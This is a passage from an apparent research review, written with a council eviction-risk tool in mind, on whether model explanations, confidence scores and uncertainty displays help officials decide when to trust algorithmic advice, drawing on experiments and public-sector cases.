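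The last two of the 12 apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the formula were less likely to correct these two prices. A two-feature formula helped people guess the model's predictions, but it didn't make them follow the good ones more closely.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layouts. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that the apartment was unusual. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the mistakes better in the third experiment, in which they estimated the price before they saw the model.

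Like a formula, a SHAP chart draws an officer's attention to the model's workings and away from the household. A short warning that few past tenancies resemble this one might therefore help the officer more than five extra bars on the chart.

### When persuasion looks like better judgement

Several earlier studies had concluded that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, objected that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with this model more often would have improved their scores.

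The same thing could happen at the council. Suppose an explanation makes officers accept 10 percentage points more of the tool's answers, whether right or wrong. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, they accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, for a net gain of six correct decisions. Yet they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a yes/no tool with accuracy *a* and a rise in acceptance of *d*, the gain is:

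*d* × (2*a* − 1)

The gain in correct decisions is 7.4 percentage points for a tool that is right 87% of the time, and zero for one that is right half the time. A council that compared only the number of correct decisions before and after adding explanations could conclude that officials had become better at judging when to trust the tool, when the explanations had only persuaded them to follow it more often.

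To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a US law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either influential words highlighted in the review or a written justification for an answer to the test question.

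People who had the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the model's confidence did. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

The researchers also tried showing evidence against the model's answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, explanations increased over-reliance less when they highlighted words supporting both possible answers. A reader who saw only the positive words might stop reading before a negative ending. In the main study, one version showed evidence for the alternative only when the model was unsure. This version may have moved people's agreement with the model in the right direction, but did not significantly improve their decisions. SHAP charts already include some contrary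 evidence, such as the −2 for repair complaints, but an officer can easily miss a short bar.

### Does the explanation make checking cheaper?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. A person can accept the model's answer, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes no effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Reading a written justification for a test answer takes about as much effort as answering the question, which may be why such explanations did not reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments.

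They tested the idea on 731 online participants in the United States, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The highlighted path reduced it only in the largest mazes |
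| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation |
| Visibility of the error | It fell to 0% among 15 people when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Reward for a correct answer | It was lower with a bonus of 50 cents than with 1 cent |

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the highlighted path helped because people could use it to check the answer. If the path went through a wall, the suggested exit was wrong. An importance chart doesn't allow this kind of check. If the council's tool outputs "yes" for a tenant who will keep her home, "arrears history +16" still accurately describes how the model reached its estimate. The officer still has to read the case file to find the mistake.

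A chart can make checking easier if the mistake is in the data. An officer who sees that arrears matter most can check the rent account first, which might take two minutes instead of 20 for the whole file. But this may save less time than it seems. If one answer in five is wrong, reading every file takes 100 minutes per mistake found, assuming she recognises them all. If only a tenth of the mistakes come from wrong arrears records, checking only the rent accounts also takes 100 minutes per mistake found.

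The theory fits the poor results for SHAP charts, but it is hard to disprove if researchers judge how much effort checking takes only after seeing the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help in medium-sized mazes too. When it didn't, they suggested that those mazes may not have been hard enough. The council could test the theory more directly by timing officers as they check answers with and without the chart.

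### Following a confidence score into error

Newer experiments have tested several kinds of explanation alongside confidence scores. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Most had little experience of such decisions. The researchers divided them into six groups:

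- One group had no AI advice.
- One saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy in earlier tests.
- Four saw the same information and one type of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP bars, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite answer.

People's odds of following the advice were about 3.4 times as high when the AI's confidence was high as when it was low. SHAP bars did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

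The results for each application reveal a more serious problem. These are averages across the five groups that received advice:

| Advice | Applications | People who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% |

On average, people followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice 69% of the time. They decided correctly in 52% of cases, but would have done so in 62.5% if they had accepted all the advice.

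The choice of applications partly explains this. The researchers deliberately included more wrong advice than the AI's 83% accuracy would produce. High-confidence advice was right in two of four cases and low-confidence advice in three of four, so the confidence score was misleading. The experiment shows how strongly a score can influence people, but it isn't a fair test of a reliable one. Before the council displays confidence scores, it should check that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

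Counterfactuals had the most promising results, though only in an unplanned analysis. Cau and Spano suggest that they encouraged people to follow correct advice, but the estimates seem to fit a different reading, that people became better at rejecting wrong advice and treated correct advice about the same as before. That would be the better result for an agency, but a new experiment would have to confirm it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP bars, and the study found no difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and the other forms of AI help.

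### Understanding a model without spotting its mistakes

Explanations can teach people how a model works without helping them catch its errors. Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, gave four groups of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States increasing amounts of information about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000. The first group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, and the third saw how well the model identified people in each income group. The fourth saw all of this and SHAP charts for the individual case and the model as a whole.

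In a test afterwards, 64% of the fourth group correctly named the feature that mattered most for a particular person, while nobody in the other groups did. The fourth group was also better at predicting the model's answers and at saying which changes would alter them, but no better at judging whether a prediction was wrong.

All three groups that saw the model's confidence made more accurate decisions than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The model helped most when it was confident and the participant was unsure. When both were confident, participants became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's help, but the drop was statistically significant only in the group with SHAP charts.

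Participants also rated how much they had relied on the model. In the group that saw only the prediction and its confidence, these ratings were 19% higher when the model was confident, but they barely changed in the groups that saw more information. The extra information may have distracted people from the confidence score or given them reasons to discount it. The study had 112 participants in four groups, too few to tell which.

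One of the added figures was also easy to misread. For each income group, participants saw the model's recall, the share of people in that group whom it correctly identifies. Papantonis and Belle discuss recall as if it were the share of the model's predictions for that group that are right, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,200 of the council's 4,000 past tenancies ended in eviction and the tool answered "yes" for 700, including 600 of the evictions. Its recall is 50%, but an officer deciding whether to believe a "yes" needs to know that 86% of those answers are right.

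### Does it help to disclose a model's limits?

An agency could instead explain a tool's weaknesses before staff start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 people in Britain, balanced by sex, age and region. Each participant rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

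Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was unsure, or one of each. A final group saw both kinds of example and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's result.

The researchers measured calibration by comparing people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the images they had seen. Only the demonstration of limitations affected ratings of individual cases compared with no examples. Its effect was significant for three of the six measures when people rated their trust, and for four when they estimated the AI's accuracy. It didn't affect their overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. Confident and unsure examples had similar effects.

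These results give little evidence about whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones, because the main analysis combined each person's ratings across the 15 cases. An average can match the AI's accuracy even if the person has not recognised a single mistake.

The set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the AI's performance. But the set of images explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so part of the effect may be arithmetic. If people give similar ratings to every set, their ratings will be close to the AI's accuracy on some sets and far from it on others.

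Calibration didn't improve steadily over the 15 cases either. But participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little chance to learn from experience. The trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* could see whether their AI teammates answered correctly. When two AI teammates disagreed, the players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

Council officers might get even less useful feedback than the people rating skin lesions. An eviction may happen months after the prediction, and if the council helps a family that then keeps its home, nobody can tell whether the model was right to predict an eviction. Officers could instead practise on past cases with known outcomes.

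### Explanations written by a machine

A language model could turn the council's five bars into a paragraph or answer an officer's questions about them. This might make the explanation easier to read without making the prediction easier to check. In the maze experiments, written directions did not reduce over-reliance because people had to trace each step themselves.

In the trivia tournament, 23 experienced players saw AI systems' answers with confidence scores and short machine-written explanations. The researchers measured 57 features of these explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether the players chose it.

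A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was the best predictor of whether the answer was right, with 76% accuracy on its own. The players' choices depended more on superficial features. The presence of quotations predicted their choices with 70% accuracy, and similarity to the question's wording predicted them with 66%. The use of specific evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correct answers and the players' choices.

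These results are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign explanations with and without quotations. They also didn't vary how fluent the text was, so the tournament can't show whether polished writing by itself increases over-reliance. Explanations may have had limited influence. Players cited them as the reason for only 4.4% of their revised answers, and cited agreement between the AI systems for 54.8%.

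The findings still suggest a risk for the council, because a language model can easily quote a tenant's file, such as a note about missed rent in March, whether or not its prediction is right. The officer can check the quotation, but a genuine record of missed rent doesn't prove that the tenant will be evicted.

Agreement could also mislead an officer. In the tournament, when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and another had the right one, the team usually failed to switch. If the council's screen showed a prediction and a paragraph written to explain it, the officer might treat them as two opinions, although the paragraph only repeats the prediction.

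### Would officers do better than online workers?

Apart from the trivia players, most participants in these experiments were online workers or members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Officers have more experience and more reason to avoid mistakes. The larger bonus in the maze experiment reduced over-reliance, so greater responsibility might do the same. But officers also have more cases waiting, so each check delays more work.

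Officials' biggest advantage over a model may be that they have information it lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this advantage by giving half of their participants a model that didn't use marital status, the most important feature. They told these participants about the omission and showed them each person's marital status. This made no significant difference to how often participants used the model's answers, and their final decisions were no more accurate overall. The model was still 83% accurate without marital status, compared with 84% for the full version, so marital status added little information beyond the other features.

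An officer's knowledge will help more if it concerns something the records don't reflect at all. For example, if she knows that a tenant's sister has agreed to pay the arrears, she can correct a "yes" that would look reasonable on the chart.

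## What changes when an explanation shows its own uncertainty?

The council could print a margin of error beside each bar, so that an officer reads "arrears history +16, give or take 6" instead of "+16". Very few experiments have tested how such a margin affects people's decisions. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and found that explanations that account for uncertainty "remain in their infancy". Most of the research dealt with one source of uncertainty at a time, such as faulty data or an unstable explanation method.

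### Showing uncertain contributions or shrinking them

The most direct test is an experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?* Participants played the part of quality inspectors at a winery. A system predicted each wine's quality on a scale from 0 to 100 using five chemical properties, and a bar for each property showed how far it moved the prediction above or below the average. Participants then gave their own score and accepted the wine if they put it above 50. The readings for alcohol and vinegar taint were noisy, and the researchers compared four displays:

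- The baseline display had ordinary bars.
- The "show" display added a margin of error to the bars.
- The "suppress" display shrank the bars for the two noisy properties and adjusted the others to compensate.
- The combined display shrank the noisy bars and also showed the smaller margins that remained.

To find the margins, the software varies a noisy reading at random within its error range and recalculates the property's contribution many times. Suppression changes the contributions themselves. The researchers used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's predictions for similar cases. LIME normally looks for the weights that match the model best. With suppression, it looks for the weights that minimise

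mismatch with the model + λ × Σ(σⱼwⱼ)²

Here wⱼ is the weight of property j, σⱼ is the uncertainty of its reading and λ sets the strength of the suppression. A large weight on a noisy property now adds to the total, so the software shifts some of the credit to properties with reliable readings. For one wine, the bars changed like this:

| Property | Ordinary bar | Suppressed bar |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (noisy) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
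| Vinegar taint (noisy) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Acidity (pH) | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphites | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The researchers analysed the answers of 131 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker used two versions of the system, with 15 wines for each. Some used a fifth version with no explanation.

| Display | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust, from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.6 | 1.35 |
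| Show | 12.0 | No significant change |
| Suppress | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Both | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Showing the margins of error increased the time people took per wine by 19.7%, from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds, but did not improve their decisions or significantly change their trust in the system. Suppression raised trust without significantly slowing people down, and it was the only display that led to significantly more correct decisions than the baseline.

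These averages may hide differences between people. In an exploratory analysis, participants who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points when they saw the margins, compared with 3.6 points for those who reported less tolerance. The same display might therefore make some officers follow the tool less closely than their colleagues. The researchers warn that their short questionnaire may not measure tolerance accurately.

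### Noisy readings are not small samples

The margins in the wine experiment came from errors in measuring the wine being inspected. The council has the same problem if a tenant's arrears appear as £900 but could be anywhere from £700 to £1,100 because a payment hasn't cleared. A small sample is a different problem. The £900 may be exact, but the tool may have learned what such a debt means from only four past tenancies. Checking the rent account would settle the amount of the debt, but it wouldn't give the tool any more past tenancies to learn from.

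The experiment also couldn't test whether people trusted the system at the right times, because its prediction was on the correct side of 50 for every wine. The wines were borderline and participants knew that the system could be wrong, but anyone who followed every prediction would have made all 15 decisions correctly. A display could therefore improve the results by making people agree with the system more often.

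Suppression raised the share of correct decisions from 84% to about 93%. If it did so only by making people agree with the model more often, they would also accept more wrong answers from a tool that makes mistakes, such as the council's. Wang, Zhang and Lim expect the combined display to cause misplaced trust when predictions are wrong, but they left that question to later research.

### Is it good to raise trust by suppressing uncertainty?

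There is a reasonable case for suppression, because an explanation that depends heavily on a noisy reading may change when someone repeats the measurement. In simulations, explanations that used suppression were often closer to the model's original prediction when the readings varied, especially where the ordinary explanation had matched the model poorly. An officer who has to discuss a case with a tenant might prefer an explanation that won't change next week.

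Suppression shortened the alcohol bar in the explanation but didn't change the model, which still relied on alcohol as much as before. Suppose the council cut the arrears bar from +16 to +8 because the rent account was out of date, and moved the other 8 points to benefit change and bereavement. An officer looking for a mistake might then open the benefit claim first, although the tool's answer still depended mainly on the outdated rent account.

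Participants in the experiment could hover over the chart to see the original bars, which reduces this danger if people do it. With suppression, participants also became more certain of their own scores, although the readings were as noisy as before. Their margins of error were 21% wider than the system's original margin with the baseline display and 3% narrower with suppression.

The council could avoid the mismatch by retraining the tool to rely less on unreliable records. A shorter arrears bar would then correctly show that arrears had less influence on the prediction. Wang, Zhang and Lim built a model like this and tested it in simulations, but they didn't use it in the experiment with people. For now, the extra trust looks more like a hazard than a benefit, because nobody has shown that this trust falls when the system is wrong.

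### How people use a margin of error

Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them university students, as they rated wines. Most understood that a noisy reading made its contribution uncertain, but they used the margins in very different ways. Some assumed the worst case and lowered their scores to be safe. One was willing to accept a borderline wine because its score might be above 50. Another believed low vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the system had given it −0.1. Seeing a margin of 1.0, she raised her score by a full point. An officer who already felt sure that a tenant would cope could likewise use a wide margin to support that belief.

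Some participants also misjudged how the uncertainties combine. One widened his margin for the total score after seeing the margins for the separate properties, although the total's margin already included them. Another expected the separate margins to add up to the total margin. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. On the council's screen, margins of 6 points for arrears and 3 for benefit change would combine to √(36 + 9), or about 6.7 points, while an officer who added them would get 9.

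Even specialists can mistake what a margin refers to. *FINCH* (2025), a tool for showing how features act together, displays the uncertainty of its explanation. In a small study of experienced machine-learning users, one participant at first took this for the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A housing officer who saw "give or take 6" beside arrears could easily conclude that the 60% estimate was accurate to within 6 points.

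The format matters too. Wang, Zhang and Lim first tried violin plots, which show the range of values a contribution might take as a shape that is widest where values are most likely. Many members of the public couldn't learn to read them, so the researchers used plain numbers instead. In pilot studies with people who read charts well, those shown violin plots trusted the system more than those shown ordinary bars. The researchers suggest that these participants appreciated the mathematical detail. If so, showing uncertainty can make a system look more trustworthy.

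### When a range isn't a margin of error

An explanation can contain ranges unrelated to sampling error. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested such ranges in counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual on the council's screen might be that the tool would have answered "no" if the arrears had been £400. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as £350 to £450.

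In the experiment, 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, and each of the others saw either SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed which changes to a house would lower its predicted price by €50,000. After practising on 40 houses, participants chose for each of 30 more whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI.

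People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect. Interval counterfactuals had also helped people make better price estimates when the AI's prediction was on screen, but had not helped them predict the AI's estimate for a new house.

For half of the last 30 houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features. On those houses, the explanations no longer had a significant effect on reliance, and all four groups chose the AI more than half the time. This is probably because people who lack information defer to the AI whatever explanation they have seen. Officers with incomplete case files might do the same.

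The study doesn't show whether people relied on the AI for the right houses, because the researchers didn't vary its accuracy. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was often sensible. The ranges also didn't reflect the strength of the evidence, so an officer would be wrong to read "£350 to £450" as a margin of error. The researchers set each range's width at 10% of the feature's full range, so a feature with four relevant cases would have had as wide a range as one with 400.

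### Does a more certain model look better?

An agency choosing between two tools might want to compare how uncertain each one is across all cases. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a display for this purpose with 196 people, who imagined buying software that recognises handwritten digits. All of them saw accuracy figures for two models. About half were also shown two other models, which were equally accurate. For each of these, they saw a map of the whole dataset that marked where the model was certain and where it was not, along with examples of single digits.

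People gave the less uncertain model better ratings, averaging 2.9 compared with 3.5 on a six-point scale where 1 was best. Newen and colleagues conclude that the display supports calibrated trust. But the preferred model seems to have had two advantages, fewer uncertain digits and uncertainty labels on digits that really were hard to read. Asked what had decided their rating, 36 people mentioned the number of uncertain points and 29 mentioned whether the labels on single digits made sense.

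Those 36 people could easily have preferred an overconfident model. Suppose the council is comparing two tools. One marks 300 tenancies as uncertain, most of them difficult cases, while the other marks only 50 and is often wrong about the rest. A buyer who only counted the uncertain cases would choose the second tool, which is worse. To separate the two reasons for trust, an experiment would need a model that marked more cases as uncertain, but marked the difficult ones.

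The maps also had no clear advantage over plain accuracy figures. People who saw them were no more satisfied with the explanation and didn't trust it more. They seemed to mistrust it slightly more. The paper calls this result significant, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. All these results are ratings, and nobody in the study had to accept or reject a model's answer.

### Experts who saw an uncertainty score

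A small medical pilot more closely resembles the officer's decision. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shows which features make a prediction uncertain. A second part of the model reconstructs the patient's data from a compressed version, and tends to do this badly when the patient is unlike those in the training data. The software multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by its importance, then adds the results to get the uncertainty score.

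In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty score was 0.916, and just over half of it (0.48) came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist objected that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. A similar display might prompt a housing officer to ask how large a tenant's benefit change was.

To test the method, the researchers gave five medical experts nine images of blood cells. Three of the model's predictions were right and six were wrong. The experts saw each prediction with its uncertainty score and rated how far they agreed with the prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

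Wang, Duell and colleagues take this as proof that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overconfidence. The pilot can't show that, because no group worked without the scores. The model also gave misleadingly low uncertainty scores to three of its six wrong predictions. Those three images account for 15 of the 30 responses, so all 12 mistakes could have come from experts who sensibly trusted a low score.

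The experts then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the prediction was right and fall when it was wrong and the uncertainty score was high. When the prediction was wrong and the score was low, the results were mixed. In four responses the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, and each time they explained that the display matched their own doubts. An explanation of uncertainty may reassure people because it points to the same difficulty they saw, even if the model's answer is wrong. The study had five experts and no control group, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

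### The missing experiment on support counts

None of these studies showed a count of past cases beside a feature. A brief search found no experiment that varies a support count or rank interval there and measures whether people follow the model.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this question. It gives the example of an aunt who sells houses in the countryside and has to value a luxury home in the city. She may be unsure because she has seen few such homes, or because their prices vary a lot. The paper describes two experiments on house prices, designed to test whether people rely on an AI differently when they know which of these kinds of uncertainty it has.

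The estimate on the council's screen could have either kind of uncertainty. If 2 of 4 similar tenancies ended in eviction, the tool has too few cases. If 200 of 400 did, it has plenty, but the outcome is hard to predict. More records would help only with the first problem. The experiments concern the uncertainty of a whole estimate, so they can't show what an officer would do with "based on 4 tenancies" next to the bereavement bar.

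Counts might make officers trust the tool too much. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for simply predicting that everyone would pass. They showed 83 people different amounts of accurate but unhelpful information about the model and the candidates.

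People who saw all the material followed 89.3% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% for those who saw less. They also reported more trust than people who saw the least. The material included the size of the dataset, but the researchers didn't test that separately. It also included the real exam results of three similar candidates, which helped to hide that the model failed every Black man. An officer could likewise learn something about a household's risk from a count of real evictions among similar tenancies, without learning how the tool treats different groups of tenants.

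A support count is more relevant than most of that material, and officials give some weight to sample sizes when they judge research, so a count could make officers more careful about weakly supported lines. It could also make every line look more scientific. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to show officers the same households and bars with no count, a low count or a high count, and include both right and wrong answers. If officers accepted more wrong answers when they saw "based on 4 tenancies" than when they saw no count, the council would be better off without the count.

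## What has happened when public agencies gave staff algorithmic scores?

Where researchers have been able to check, officials have mostly not followed algorithmic scores blindly. The evidence comes from experiments with invented cases and from a few agencies that opened their records. The field studies tested scores rather than lists of factors, so they are better evidence of how far staff follow a tool than of whether explanations help.

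### Do people defer to a score because a machine produced it?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Researchers have documented it mainly in aviation and healthcare. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it in public decisions.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had produced it. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

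The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, and a colleague who scored 6 or 8 had the negative one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher who scored 4 was following the score over the written evaluation. If people had automation bias, more of them would do this when they thought the score came from an algorithm.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
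|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The source of the score made no significant difference to whether citizens, who can serve on Dutch school boards, followed it. The civil servants, who worked in ministries, local government, the police and other bodies, were significantly less likely to follow a score from the algorithm than one from the consultants.

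These results don't show whether people relied on the score too much or too little, because the task had no right answer. About nine in ten participants overrode a score with a stated accuracy of 95%, which could equally be under-reliance. Contrary evidence was also unusually easy to find, because the written evaluation appeared next to the score. By contrast, a housing officer who sees "60%" and five bars has to open the case file to find any.

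### Does a score count for more when it fits a stereotype?

People might instead accept a score when it fits a stereotype and override it when it doesn't, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In study 2, they tested this by giving the teacher with the lowest score a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for the others. In study 3, they repeated this with the civil servants. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent followed the score and let this teacher go.

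| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, citizens let the teacher go in 12.3% of cases if she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Nearly all of it came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects both kinds of advice, because the contrast between the two sources could be due to chance. That is fair, but the gap among people who thought an algorithm had produced the score was one percentage point, which is very little evidence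 that people follow algorithms selectively.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go. This may be because the Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its inputs, to flag benefit applications for closer scrutiny. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand but still wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

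A third of the civil servants mentioned this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them warier of algorithms and more alert to discrimination. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. But a panel with links to the government ran the survey, so some respondents may have wanted to appear unbiased. Without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

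### Advice that matches an officer's own judgement

Officials may also prefer advice that fits their professional experience. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places.

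The researchers had interviewed police officers to find out which place they would choose from experience. Cash machine robbers, for example, almost always escape by motorway, so a place near the motorway matched the officers' judgement and the other place contradicted it. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
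|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice significantly more, by about 0.4 points. Explanations had no significant effect.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow AI advice that confirms what they already thought, but their results support a weaker claim. Officers' trust was above the middle of the scale even for advice that contradicted their views. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so a difference of 0.4 points would correspond to only about 10% higher odds.

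The explanations gave officers little to check. In the robbery scenario, the AI's reason for recommending the place near the motorway was that robbers often flee that way, and its reason for the other place was that the suspects couldn't then escape into the neighbouring town. Both reasons sound sensible, so an officer couldn't use them to tell good advice from bad.

Trusting advice more when it matches your own view can be reasonable. If a housing officer has visited a tenant and is already worried, a "yes" from the tool adds a second piece of evidence. It adds much less if her worry comes from the same rent account that the tool used, because any error in the account would affect both her judgement and the tool's output.

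### Do explanations help people find wrong advice?

An experiment on police patrols used a display more like the council's. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to choose where to send a patrol. Participants read investigation notes, made an initial choice, saw an AI's choice and then made a final one. Some also saw how much each factor had contributed, the AI's confidence and a similar past case, as text, graphics or both.

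The AI was right in four of the eight rounds. On average, the officers chose correctly about four times, and members of the public about three times. The officers would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation. No form of explanation improved people's ability to tell when to follow the AI. But officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41 for the other displays.

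With 12 officers spread over four displays, that increase in trust could easily be chance. The researchers had also fixed which answers counted as right to balance the rounds, so participants may not have had enough evidence to work out the right answers. Twelve members of the public gave another reason for over-reliance. They said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

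Readable rules had better results in the experiment reported in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020). The participants, mainly master's students preparing for government work, decided whether to grant Dutch asylum and residence applications. They worked without help, with a suggestion from a rule-based system whose rules they could read, or with a suggestion and a certainty figure from a machine-learning system. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

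| Participants | No suggestion | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| With experience | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

A yes/no suggestion that is right only half the time carries no information by itself, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the rules, the certainty figures or errors that were easy to recognise. Participants could check a rule, but not an importance chart, against the facts of an application. The two systems also made different kinds of mistake, which may explain some of the gap between them of about one case in 30.

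Janssen and colleagues suggest that experience combined with an explainable system helps people detect wrong suggestions. But they counted participants as experienced if they had applied for a Dutch visa or residence permit, not if they had decided applications. Experienced participants made four more correct decisions than the others without any suggestion and about three more with the rules, so there is no sign that explanations made experience more valuable.

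### What call workers did when the scores were wrong

A software fault once showed false scores to child-protection staff in Allegheny County, something researchers could not ethically do in a real office. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for calls about possible child abuse or neglect. It gives each case a score from 1 to 20, using the predicted chances that a child will enter out-of-home care or be the subject of another call. If the score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

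The fault made database queries return zeros for some inputs, so some displayed scores were wrong, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' actions.

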